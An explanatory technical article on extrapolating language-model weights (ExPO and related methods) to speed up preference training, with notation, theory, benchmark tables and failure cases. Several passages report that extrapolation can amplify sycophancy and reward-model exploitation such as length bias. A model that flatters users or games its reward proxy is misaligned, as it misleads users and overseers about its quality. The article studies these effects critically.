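# Extrapolating model weights to speed up alignment training, and how far the result can be trusted

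## What it means to extrapolate a model's weights

Weight extrapolation creates a new version of a neural network from saved versions of it. A researcher takes two versions from a training run, calculates how much each weight (a number inside the network) changed between them, and changes it further in the same direction. No training step produces the resulting network. The arithmetic takes very little computation compared with training, so researchers have tried it both to replace the later part of a run and to improve models from runs that had already ended. Most of this work concerns large language models, particularly the late stages of their training, when developers shape how a model answers people and how well it solves problems with checkable answers.

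Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its weights are the numbers that determine those probabilities, and a large model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each meant to improve the model's score on some objective. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the full list of weights, written θ, at one point in training. Two checkpoints of the same network have the same number of weights in the same places, so we can subtract one from the other.

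### The stages of training

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document a full training pipeline in *Olmo 3* and publish checkpoints from every stage. The pipeline begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a collection of up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. Two shorter stages on selected data follow. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush and then continued with fragments about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

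That further training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. Preference training then uses judgements about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict those judgements, then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. They normally subtract a KL penalty from the score, a term that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the SFT checkpoint. A coefficient β sets the penalty's strength.

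Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model and, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) puts it, without reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model. The method rests on a formula that *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out. If r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, the model that best balances reward against the KL penalty is

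π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, the formula gives a reward for any model: an answer has a high implied reward if the model has made it much more probable than the reference model does. DPO trains on that implied reward directly.

The last stage in Olmo 3 is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks each answer, such as the result of a math problem. A common RLVR algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which raises the probability of answers that score above the average of a group sampled for the same prompt. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the credit for each answer as its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers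 out of eight are right, each right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer receives the same credit, including the correct steps in a wrong answer.

On a cluster with 1,024 processors, pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model and the follow-up stages of pretraining took about 47 days, and the later stages took about nine. Those nine days included running each stage several times with different settings. If extrapolation works, it would save time on repeated runs like these.

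### Interpolation and extrapolation

Let θ0 be the earlier checkpoint, θ1 the later one, and Δθ = θ1 − θ0 the weight difference. Every point on the straight line through the two has the form

θ_new = θ0 + s(θ1 − θ0).

The extrapolation ratio s is the total distance from the earlier checkpoint, as a multiple of Δθ. The formula returns the earlier checkpoint at s = 0 and the later one at s = 1. Values in between give interpolation, a blend of the two models, and values above 1 give extrapolation. The extrapolation strength α is often more convenient because it measures only the distance past the later checkpoint, so that s = 1 + α and θ_new = θ1 + αΔθ.

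Suppose training moves a network's two weights from (1.00, 2.00) to (1.02, 1.97), so the weight difference is (0.02, −0.03). The halfway blend is (1.01, 1.985). Extrapolating with α = 2 adds twice the difference to the later checkpoint and gives (1.06, 1.91), which is s = 3 measured from the start.

A network's output may not change in a straight line even when its weights do. Suppose this small network multiplies its input by both weights, so that an input of 1 gives an output of 2 + 0.01s − 0.0006s². The output rises from 2.0000 to 2.0094 during training and to 2.0246 at s = 3, slightly below the straight-line forecast of 2.0282. It peaks near s = 8 and is below its starting value by s = 17, although the weights never changed direction. A real model has many layers that multiply and apply nonlinear functions to one another's outputs, so how far its weights can be extrapolated before something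 similar happens has to be found by experiment.

### One operation, several notations

The literature uses α for different quantities, and confusing them can put the result off by a whole Δθ. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ExPO, which extrapolates from an SFT checkpoint through a preference-trained one. Its α is the extra distance past the preference-trained checkpoint. Wang and colleagues, who work with RLVR, use the total ratio. They write it as β when extrapolating weights (unrelated to the β of the KL penalty) and as α when extrapolating logits, the raw token scores that become probabilities. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) fits a line through many early checkpoints and specifies the training step to predict. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) draws its line between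 two coding models trained separately from the same SFT checkpoint. One had a loose reward that accepted programs that pass only small tests, and the other had a strict reward that also required speed on large inputs. Its α is a position on that line, with the loose model at 0 and the strict model at 1.

| Work | Endpoints | Its symbol | Ratio s | Strength α | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng, Wang and colleagues | SFT checkpoint, preference-trained checkpoint | α, extra distance | 1 + symbol | symbol | 0.5 means s = 1.5 |
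| Wang and colleagues, weights | two checkpoints of one RLVR run | β, total ratio | symbol | symbol − 1 | steps 0 and 300, target 900: s = 3, α = 2 |
| Wang and colleagues, logits | outputs of two such checkpoints | α, total ratio | symbol | symbol − 1 | 2 means s = 2, α = 1 |
| Wei and colleagues | all checkpoints up to step T_cut | target step T | about T/T_cut | about T/T_cut − 1 | 75 steps, target 500: s ≈ 6.7, α ≈ 5.7 |
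| Zheng, Chambon and colleagues | loose-reward model, strict-reward model | α, position on the line | symbol | symbol − 1 | 2 means s = 2, α = 1 |

For the two-weight network above, "α = 2" gives (1.06, 1.91) in the ExPO convention but (1.04, 1.94) in the coding convention. From here on, α means the extra distance and s the total distance. The entry for Wei and colleagues is approximate because their fitted line may not pass exactly through any two checkpoints.

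### History: from averaging to arithmetic

Researchers studied straight lines between sets of network weights well before anyone applied them to language-model training. In *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014) found that training error falls mostly smoothly along the line from a network's random starting weights to its final ones. *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (2020), however, reported that in larger networks the error stays high until close to the final weights.

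In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starts. Halfway along the straight line between two such networks, test error reached 90% for one architecture on a ten-class task, which is no better than guessing. Yet a path with a single bend joined the same two networks with almost no rise in error, a property called mode connectivity. *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018) showed that averaging weights from several points in a training run gives a network that does better on new data, with almost no extra computation.

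The straight line itself is usable because the checkpoints share a training history. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) copied a network at different points in training and finished training the two copies on differently ordered data. When they made the copies at the very start, the line between the finished networks usually crossed a region of high error, but error along the line hardly rose when they copied after about 3% of training for a small classifier, or 20% for a larger one. Checkpoints from one fine-tuning run share their early training in the same way, since they all descend from the same pretrained model. But these experiments tested only the line between two trained networks, so they give no guarantee about the line beyond either end.

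In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues did go beyond the two endpoints. They subtracted a pretrained model's weights from those of a fine-tuned copy and called the difference a task vector, which they could add to or subtract from a model. Adding several vectors produced models that could do several tasks. Subtracting one is extrapolation in the opposite direction, with a negative s. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of its outputs that a classifier marked as toxic fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. A random vector of the same size had no effect, so the vector's direction mattered. They still had to choose the step size using held-out data. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*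 (2026) explains that such trials are necessary because the effects of added vectors can interact in a nonlinear network, and simple linear models do not predict the outcome.

### Catching up and overshooting

People extrapolate for two purposes. The first is catching up, in which a developer stops a run early and tries to predict the weights that the longer run would have produced. Wei and colleagues, for example, used the first 75 steps of a 500-step RLVR run to predict the model at step 500. Anyone who doubts the prediction can run the remaining steps and compare the two models.

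"Where the longer run would have ended" can refer to weights or to scores, and a prediction can be close on scores but not on weights. The predicted model of Wei and colleagues got 71.6% on a set of mathematics problems, against 71.5% for the trained one. But its total change in weights from the base model was 2.7 times as large as the trained model's and pointed in a rather different direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.35 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 no relation). So the method found a model that does mathematics about as well, but an equal score on one benchmark does not establish that the two models behave alike elsewhere.

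Overshooting starts from a finished run and goes past its end. Zheng, Wang and colleagues did this with twelve publicly available models, hoping for improvement that ordinary training had missed. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues went past their strict-reward model to reduce the slow code that the loose reward had encouraged. There is no later checkpoint to compare with, so the extrapolated model can be judged only by its own test results. The two purposes can overlap. ExPO picks α by searching for the highest reward score, even when it starts from a run that stopped early, and nothing in that search keeps it from going past the point where the full run would have ended.

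The choice of score therefore matters a lot, and in this literature "alignment" mostly means a preference score. Zheng, Wang and colleagues treat alignment as a single number that training increases. They estimate it with a reward model and with AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of a GPT-4 baseline. Neither directly measures whether a model is honest or refuses to help with something dangerous. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and calls the reward "at best a proxy objective", meaning a measurable stand-in for what people want.

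The stand-in can improve while honesty gets worse. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through its later training and measured sycophantic agreement, the tendency to go along with a user whether or not the user is right. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed up through RLVR. The weight difference from that DPO stage contains the added sycophancy along with any improvements, so extrapolating it may well increase both.

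## Extrapolating from two checkpoints after preference training

Zheng and colleagues posted ExPO, their method for extrapolating past a preference-trained checkpoint, in April 2024 under the title *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*. They published a revised version at the ACL conference in July 2025. They tested the method on checkpoints from much shorter preference-training runs than usual, to catch up with full training, and on finished models, to go beyond it.

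### The procedure

A developer who has both checkpoints also needs a reward model and a set of prompts. The steps are:

1. Subtract the SFT weights θ0 from the preference-trained weights θ1 to get Δθ.
2. Pick several values of α and build the model θ1 + αΔθ for each.
3. Have all of these models answer the same held-out prompts.
4. Score the answers with the reward model and average the scores for each α.
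5. Keep the model with the highest average, or θ1 itself if no extrapolated model beats it.

The same α multiplies the change in every weight, so the search only has to choose one number. Zheng and colleagues used about 1,000 prompts from the development set of UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions with pairs of answers and GPT-4's judgement of which is better. Their reward model was a public one built on Mistral 7B. The tested models' developers had not used it for training or labelling, so the models could not have been fitted to its particular weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues sampled the answers randomly with a small penalty on repetition, which may raise the scores of an extrapolated model that would otherwise repeat itself.

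The idea came from experiments with interpolation. A blend of an SFT model and a preference-trained model usually scores somewhere between the two. Zheng and colleagues supposed that the preference-trained model might itself be a blend of the SFT model and a better model, θ2, that nobody had trained:

θ1 = (1 − γ)θ0 + γθ2.

Solving for θ2 gives θ1 + αΔθ, with α = 1/γ − 1. An α of 2.5, for example, treats the trained model as 29% of the way from the SFT model to the better one. The algebra works for any γ, so it doesn't show that the better model exists.

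### The first-order argument

The theoretical case for ExPO is a short piece of calculus. Let Ω(θ) be a single number for how well a model with weights θ satisfies the preferences. Its gradient ∇Ω(θ) lists how fast Ω changes as each weight changes. If the step from θ0 to θ1 is small enough, a straight-line approximation gives the new score:

Ω(θ1) ≈ Ω(θ0) + ∇Ω(θ0)·Δθ.

If training worked, Ω(θ1) is higher than Ω(θ0), so the term ∇Ω(θ0)·Δθ must be positive. The extrapolated model lies at θ0 + (1 + α)Δθ. If that larger step is also small enough, the same approximation gives

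Ω(θ2) ≈ Ω(θ0) + (1 + α)∇Ω(θ0)·Δθ.

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves

Ω(θ2) − Ω(θ1) ≈ α∇Ω(θ0)·Δθ ≈ α[Ω(θ1) − Ω(θ0)].

So if preference training raised the score by 4 points, extrapolating with α = 0.5 should add about 2 more.

In practice the score peaks and then falls as α grows, so the procedure needs a search, even though the gain in the last line grows without limit. The argument also holds only if the score is still rising at θ1. If training had already reached the highest point on the line, any further step would lower the score, however small Δθ was.

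In the 2024 version, Zheng and colleagues gave two reasons to think that training usually stops short of that point. The KL penalty holds the model close to the SFT checkpoint, and the training signal is noisy because it comes only from judgements of finished answers. If the KL penalty is the main reason, ExPO improves the model by loosening a constraint that developers impose on purpose, partly to stop the model from exploiting errors in its reward model.

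As evidence that the step is small, Zheng and colleagues measured Δθ with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The distance was 0.0357 from the SFT model to the DPO model and 0.9882 from the pretrained model to the SFT model, about 28 times as far. Even nine times the DPO distance would be only about a third of the SFT distance. Extrapolating from a pretrained model through an SFT model usually brought no improvement, as one would expect if the larger step is too long for the approximation.

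A small norm doesn't guarantee that the score changes almost linearly, though, because a score can bend sharply over a short distance. Interpolated models provide more direct evidence. Their scores usually fall between those of the two endpoints, so the score seems to rise fairly steadily from θ0 to θ1, with no sign of a sharp dip or peak. Finding out whether it keeps rising past θ1 requires building and testing the extrapolated models.

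### AlpacaEval and MT-Bench

Most of the evidence for ExPO comes from two benchmarks on which another language model grades the answers. One is AlpacaEval 2.0, which consists of single-turn instructions. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes them as straightforward tasks such as recommendations, question answering and open-ended writing. For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better than its own, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. A model the judge considered equal to GPT-4 Turbo would get 50%.

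The judge tends to favour longer answers, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled (LC) win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. The LC win rate has a rank correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. That correlation is across different models, and may not hold for variants of one model that a developer has selected by reward score.

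Length control also doesn't stop answers from growing. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), over three rounds of preference training, a version of Mistral 7B's LC win rate against GPT-4o rose from 6.77% to 18.44%, while its average answer grew to 7,506 characters, more than five times the original length. Some of the longer answers may have been better, but few users would want every answer to grow that much.

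MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories that include writing, mathematics and coding. GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10 without comparing it with another model's. MT-Bench covers more kinds of task than AlpacaEval and tests whether a model can keep up a conversation. But it has only 160 answers per model, so small differences in score mean little.

### Extrapolating from shortened runs

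For their controlled experiment, Zheng and colleagues used DPO to train zephyr-7b-sft, a 7-billion-parameter model built on Mistral, on the 61,000 preference pairs in UltraFeedback. One pass through the data took 478 steps. They also trained separate copies of the SFT model for 10%, 20% and 40% of those steps, on random samples of the data, then applied ExPO to all four DPO models. In the table, each arrow points from the ordinary DPO model to the extrapolated one.

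| Share of 478 steps | Best α | Reward score | Win rate | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (SFT model) | – | – | 4.7% | 8.7% |
| 10% | 8.0 | 3.59 → 5.82 | 5.9% → 17.9% | 10.4% → 16.3% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 4.37 → 6.08 | 8.6% → 22.7% | 12.9% → 21.3% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 5.30 → 5.80 | 12.1% → 17.7% | 14.6% → 16.6% |
| 100% | 0.3 | 5.66 → 5.81 | 14.7% → 18.0% | 17.3% → 20.2% |

The 20% run gave the best result, an LC win rate of 21.3% after about 96 steps of DPO and extrapolation with α = 2.5. The full run of 478 steps reached 17.3%. This is the basis for the claim in the paper's abstract that a model with a fifth of the training can outperform the fully trained one. Extrapolation also improved the 10% and 40% runs, but only to 16.3% and 16.6%, slightly below the full run.

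Oddly, the 40% run did much worse than the 20% run after extrapolation. Zheng and colleagues think that longer training teaches the model more of the data's bias towards long answers, which makes the direction of Δθ worse. But the full run, which had the most training, recovered to 20.2%. There was only one training run at each length, so chance differences between runs could explain part of this pattern.

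The reward model and AlpacaEval also rank the models differently. All four extrapolated models have a higher reward score than the fully trained DPO model's 5.66, but only the 20% and 100% ones have a higher LC win rate. A developer using only the reward model would have accepted the 10% and 40% models as improvements on the full run, even though their AlpacaEval win rates were slightly lower after correcting for length.

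Length probably accounts for much of the disagreement. On the development prompts, extrapolation raised the 20% model's average answer length from 294 tokens to 567. In its training data, the preferred answers average only 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277. DPO had trained the model to mildly prefer longer answers, and extrapolation made its answers much longer than the ones it was trained on.

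These results also allow a rough check of the first-order formula, using the LC win rate for Ω. For the 20% run, training raised the rate from 8.7% to 12.9%, so α = 2.5 should add 2.5 × 4.2 = 10.5 points and give 23.4%. The actual figure was 21.3%. The forecasts for the 40% and 100% runs, about 17.6% and 19.9%, are within a point of the results. For the 10% run, however, the formula gives 24.0% and the model got 16.3%. Measurement error could explain part of that gap, since α = 8 turns a one-point error in the initial gain into an eight-point error in the forecast. Curvature is the other likely cause.

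The 2024 version included an even shorter run, with 5% of the data. Training raised the model's LC win rate only from 8.7% to 9.1%, but extrapolating with α = 25 raised it to 14.7%. So the weight change already had a useful direction after about 24 steps, when the AlpacaEval score had barely improved.

### What the shortcut costs

Full DPO training took about 12 GPU hours, and the 20% run with extrapolation took about 3. A fifth of 12 hours is 2.4, which leaves a little over half an hour for the α search, which tried four values for the 20% run. Testing each value requires making a new copy of the model, generating answers and scoring them. This needs no gradients, so the hardware can be much cheaper. Zheng and colleagues trained on four 80-gigabyte GPUs, but a single 24-gigabyte GPU is enough to generate answers with a 7-billion-parameter model.

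The saving of about 9 GPU hours assumes that the developer already knows to stop at 20%. Zheng and colleagues learned this by trying several lengths. Training at 10%, 20% and 40% takes about 8.4 GPU hours in total, and three searches, each taking a similar amount of time, bring the total to roughly 10, close to the 12 hours needed for the full run. The method would therefore save time mainly for a developer who repeats similar runs and finds that the same stopping point keeps working. The 12 hours exclude the time needed to make the SFT checkpoint, which both approaches require.

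### Twelve released models

Zheng and colleagues extrapolated twelve released models with between 1.8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Five were trained with DPO on a fixed dataset, two with iterative DPO, which collects new answers and judgements between rounds, and five with RLHF. They could not include many better-known models because the developers had published only the final checkpoint. The search for α covered values from 0.1 to 0.5.

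| Model | Best α | Gain in win rate (points) | LC win rate | Gain on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B alpha | 0.3 | 3.8 | 10.0% → 13.6% | 0.02 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | 0.1 | 0.9 | 13.2% → 14.0% | 0.04 |
| Tülu 2 7B | 0.5 | 3.0 | 10.2% → 11.7% | 0.03 |
| Tülu 2 13B | 0.5 | 4.3 | 15.5% → 17.6% | 0.26 |
| Tülu 2 70B | 0.5 | 7.6 | 21.2% → 25.7% | 0.24 |
| Snorkel 7B | 0.3 | 4.1 | 24.0% → 26.4% | 0.07 |
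| Llama 3 8B (iterative DPO) | 0.3 | 3.5 | 36.0% → 37.8% | 0.37 |
| Starling 7B alpha | 0.2 | 3.2 | 18.3% → 19.5% | 0.09 |
| Starling 7B beta | 0.5 | 3.0 | 25.8% → 26.4% | 0.08 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.0% → 4.3% | 0.08 |
| InternLM2 7B | 0.5 | 7.6 | 18.3% → 22.7% | 0.08 |
| InternLM2 20B | 0.5 | 10.1 | 24.9% → 27.2% | 0.13 |

Every model improved on every measure, but mostly by small amounts. The average gain was 4.4 points in the plain win rate but only 2.1 in the LC win rate, which controls for length. For InternLM2 20B, the gains were 10.1 and 2.4 points. On MT-Bench, eight of the twelve models gained less than 0.1 points on a ten-point scale. The 2024 version reported the largest gain, 0.66, for InternLM2 7B, but this was based on an incorrect starting score of 7.14. The 2025 version corrects that score to 7.72, which reduces the gain to 0.08.

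The gains of less than a point for Zephyr beta, Starling beta and InternLM2 1.8B could easily be chance. On the same benchmark, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report standard errors of 0.9 to 1.8 points for the LC win rates of various models. These figures are only a rough guide, because those models scored higher than most of the twelve and a comparison on identical prompts cancels some of the noise.

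The twelve results together are stronger evidence than any one alone. If extrapolation were equally likely to raise or lower a score, all twelve scores would rise about once in 4,096 tries. The models aren't fully independent, since several belong to the same families and one judge graded them all, but it would still be surprising if this were only noise. The small average improvement, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, seems real. These scores don't show whether the models became more accurate or safer, and Zheng and colleagues found that extrapolation usually increased the alignment tax on other tasks.

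For seven of the twelve models, the best α was 0.5, the largest value in the search. Larger values might have raised the reward score further, so the table may understate how much the method can improve it.

### Seven other preference algorithms

The first-order argument doesn't depend on how preference training produced θ1, so ExPO should also work with methods other than DPO and RLHF. Zheng and colleagues tried it on 14 models that another research group had already trained with seven other algorithms. That group had applied each algorithm once to a Mistral SFT checkpoint and once to a Llama 3 one, and had tuned the settings carefully.

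Extrapolation raised the reward score for 13 of them, by 0.02 to 0.47 for the Mistral models and by 0.11 to 0.71 for the Llama 3 models. By comparison, training with the seven algorithms had raised the Mistral model's score by 0.87 to 2.91. The exception was the Mistral model trained with KTO, an algorithm that learns from answers marked individually as good or bad instead of from pairs. No α from 0.1 to 0.5 improved it. KTO had also raised the Mistral model's score the least of the seven algorithms, from 2.97 to 3.84, so its Δθ may have been a poor direction to follow. The Llama 3 model trained with KTO did improve, by 0.19.

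This evidence is weaker than the AlpacaEval results because the reported scores come from the same prompts and reward model that were used to select α. If a developer tries five models and reports the best, random variation alone can make it look slightly better than the original, and could easily produce a gain of 0.02. The search also rejects extrapolated models that score worse, so they never appear in the table. The larger gains, such as 0.71 for the Llama 3 model trained with CPO (contrastive preference optimization), are more persuasive, but testing on a second set of prompts would have made them much more so.

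### Is the comparison fair?

Unlike the ordinary DPO model, ExPO benefits from 1,000 extra prompts and a second model used to choose among several candidates. Zheng and colleagues themselves raised the issue of the extra prompts in the 2024 version, and responded by training each ordinary DPO model further on the development set. This also gave the ordinary models the preference labels for those prompts, which ExPO never uses.

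The extra training made almost no difference. It raised the 20% model's reward score from 4.37 to 4.46, against 6.08 with ExPO, and slightly lowered the fully trained model's score from 5.66 to 5.64, against 5.81 with ExPO. So the extra prompts alone do not explain the result. But a thousand pairs make only about eight steps at the batch size used, so a large change was unlikely. The reply also does not address the use of the same reward model both to select the highest-scoring ExPO candidate and to measure which model won.

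A fairer baseline would also use the reward model to choose among several candidates. Another experiment in the paper provides one. It ran DPO with 20% of the steps at three learning rates (the size of each training step), and the best of the three had a reward score of 5.33 without extrapolation. That achieves a little over half of the improvement that ExPO brought, but took three short training runs. ExPO still scores higher and uses less compute, but its lead is much smaller than its lead over the untuned DPO model.

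AlpacaEval gives a cleaner test because neither its prompts nor its judge was used to choose α. But the judge is a version of GPT-4, and GPT-4 also labelled the data that trained the zephyr models. Any preference the labeller and judge share for a certain format or tone would count as better alignment. A test with human judges would be more convincing.

Zheng and colleagues used one random seed, 42, to sample answers for nearly all of their evaluations, and they report one training run for each setting. We can use a single run to estimate the variation between prompts, but not the variation between training runs. A second 20% run, with a different sample of the data, might extrapolate to 21% again or to 17%, which would match full training instead of beating it.

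### Later use and replication

At NVIDIA, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used ExPO to improve a reward model. Their θ0 was a 70-billion-parameter model trained to predict helpfulness ratings, and θ1 was the same model after further training on which of two answers people preferred. They tried extrapolation factors from 1.1 to 2.0, found 1.6 best, then searched around it in steps of 0.01 and settled on 1.52. Since their range starts just above 1, the factor is probably the total ratio s, which would make α about 0.52.

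The extrapolated reward model scored 94.1 on RewardBench, up from 93.7. Each of the benchmark's 2,985 tests checks whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. Accuracy rose on reasoning and safety, did not change on difficult chat questions, and fell slightly on ordinary chat. Part of the 0.4-point improvement could be due to chance, because the extrapolation factor was the best of 28 tried.

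NVIDIA then used this reward model in reinforcement learning to train a chat model, whose LC win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 38.1% to 57.6%. The comparison runs used an older reward model trained on different data, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from extrapolation. Still, NVIDIA found ExPO useful enough to build into a model it released.

*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) applies weight extrapolation to models that generate test scenarios. It starts from two specialist models, one trained to make realistic scenarios and the other adversarial ones, and extrapolates to scenarios more adversarial than the second model's. *EpiCoDe* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combines extrapolation with contrastive decoding, which chooses each token by comparing the predictions of two models.

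Two other papers use the name ExPO for methods unrelated to weight extrapolation. *ExPO* (2025) trains models on their own explanations of correct answers, and *expo* (2026) adjusts the KL penalty during reinforcement learning. Their results are therefore not evidence about the method described here.

The NVIDIA and scenario-generation work shows that other groups were able to use extrapolation, but neither repeats the comparison between a fifth of a preference-training run and a full run. The results for finished models are easier to check. The *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* collection on Hugging Face has 25 items, including Tülu 2 7B extrapolated with α = 0.5, so anyone with a suitable GPU can compare an extrapolated model with the original on prompts that were not used to choose α.

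## Choosing which checkpoints to extrapolate from

In the shortened DPO runs, the model with 40% of the training scored higher than the model with 20%, but the 20% model did better after extrapolation. So a checkpoint's score is a poor guide to how well it will extrapolate. Extrapolation helps only if the weight difference Δθ points towards behaviour the developer wants.

### What the weight difference contains

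Δθ contains everything that changed between two checkpoints, wanted or not. Suppose we could split it into a part u that makes answers more helpful and a part v that does something else, such as making them longer. The extrapolated model would then be

θ0 + (1 + α)u + (1 + α)v.

Extrapolation multiplies the intended changes and the side effects by the same factor, so it can't improve the ratio between them. At α = 2.5, both become 3.5 times as large, and a side effect too small to notice in the trained model may become obvious.

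Zheng and colleagues tested this with answer length. They repeated the 10% DPO run, but sorted the training data to favour long answers instead of sampling it at random.

| Data for the 10% run | Reward score before extrapolation | Reward score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 3.59 | 5.82 | 2.23 |
| Sorted to favour long answers | 4.62 | 4.69 | 0.07 |

The sorted data produced a model that was about a point better before extrapolation and more than a point worse after it. A developer who compared only the two DPO models would have picked the wrong one to extrapolate.

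The reward model's bias toward longer answers probably explains much of this. In the 2024 version of the paper, the best extrapolated models usually gave answers averaging 500 to 600 tokens, and longer answers brought no lasting improvement. The score therefore rises with length only up to a point, and a model that has already learned to write long answers has already made most of that gain.

Growth in answer length also limits how much extrapolation can amplify the other changes. Extrapolating the ordinary 20% model with α = 2.5 added about 270 tokens to its average answer, or roughly 110 per unit of α. Suppose another model starts at 400 tokens and gains 400 per unit. Its average answer reaches 550 tokens, which is too long, at α ≈ 0.4. At that point the other changes in Δθ, including any helpful ones, are only 1.4 times their original size, compared with 3.5 times for the ordinary model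 at α = 2.5.

Other side effects, such as the sycophancy that Olmo 3 picked up during DPO, are harder to spot than changes in length. If the reward model scores agreeable answers higher, the search for α would even favour more sycophancy.

### Better models that extrapolate worse

Extrapolation raised the reward score of the 20% run with default settings from 4.37 to 6.08. Zheng and colleagues repeated the run with two and three epochs (passes through the data) and with higher learning rates, including one four times the default. These changes generally improved the DPO model, but extrapolation then brought a smaller gain or none, and the score never reached 6.08.

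If extrapolating from a better-trained model gives a lower peak, the direction itself was worse. If extra training had only moved the model further along the same line, extrapolation would still reach the same best point, with a smaller α. Having less far to go therefore can't fully explain why a better-trained model gains less.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to its training data and learned the length bias. The answer lengths support this, because after more epochs or at higher learning rates, even a small α made answers much longer without improving reward much. Their explanation is still a conjecture, since other kinds of overfitting can also make answers longer. The experiment with sorted data is better evidence that length bias can make a direction worse for extrapolation, because in it they changed the bias on purpose.

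Changing the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, produced an even clearer reversal. Of the optimizers compared, AdaGrad produced the weakest DPO model but the best extrapolated one, and RMSprop did the opposite.

The reason may be that AdaGrad's steps tend to shrink during training. It divides each weight's step by the square root of the sum of all that weight's past squared gradients, and this sum can only grow. RMSprop instead uses a moving average, in which the influence of old gradients fades, so its steps can stay large. If both ran at the same learning rate, AdaGrad probably moved the weights a shorter distance, and its model may resemble one that stopped training early. Comparing the norms of the two weight differences would be a simple check.

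Extrapolation works less well, however, when the checkpoint has seen too little data. After only 5% of the data, the DPO model scored 3.13, and the best extrapolation from it reached 4.79, well below the 5.82 and 6.08 reached from the 10% and 20% runs. With so few examples, Δθ contains a lot of noise from the particular batches the model saw. The best stopping point was later than 5% but before the end of training.

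Overshooting the best α also does more harm with later checkpoints. For the 40% model, the best α was 0.5, and at α = 0.6 the model was already worse than without extrapolation. The 10% model still improved greatly at both α = 5 and α = 10.

The best checkpoint to deploy may therefore be a poor one to extrapolate from, and a developer who keeps only the highest-scoring checkpoint may delete the one more useful for extrapolation. Saving several requires only extra storage, about 14 gigabytes each for a 7-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision. However, Zheng and colleagues trained a separate model for each run length. Checkpoints saved partway through one long run may behave differently, because the learning rate usually falls during a run and would still be high at that point.

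### Pairs that failed

In the 2024 version, Zheng and colleagues also tried extrapolating from four pairs other than an SFT checkpoint and the preference-trained model built from it. None of them improved with α from 0.1 to 0.5.

| Earlier model | Later model | Relationship | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | pretrained model and its SFT version | score fell |
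| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | SFT models from different base models | collapse |
| OpenChat 3.5 | OpenChat 3.5-0106 | SFT models trained separately from one base model | no benefit |
| Gemma 7B IT | Gemma 1.1 7B IT | RLHF models trained separately from one base model | no benefit |

Zheng and colleagues think the two Mistral Instruct models collapsed because no low-error path of the right kind connects models from different bases. This is the best supported of their explanations, since it matches earlier results for image classifiers trained from different random starts. *Rewarded soups* (2023) shows that models that start from the same pretrained weights, by contrast, stay linearly connected even after reinforcement learning with different rewards, so blends of them work.

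But a shared base is not enough, because the OpenChat models share a base, as do the Gemma models, and extrapolation failed for both pairs. Zheng and colleagues suggest that for these pairs, the preference score rises from the first model to a peak between the two and then falls. The later model could then score higher than the earlier one but still lie past the peak, where extrapolating would lower the score. Scoring a few blends of the two models would test this.

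A short calculation gives another possible reason. Suppose two sibling models come from a common ancestor θ*, and their training added changes a and b. Extrapolating from the first through the second gives

θ* + b + α(b − a).

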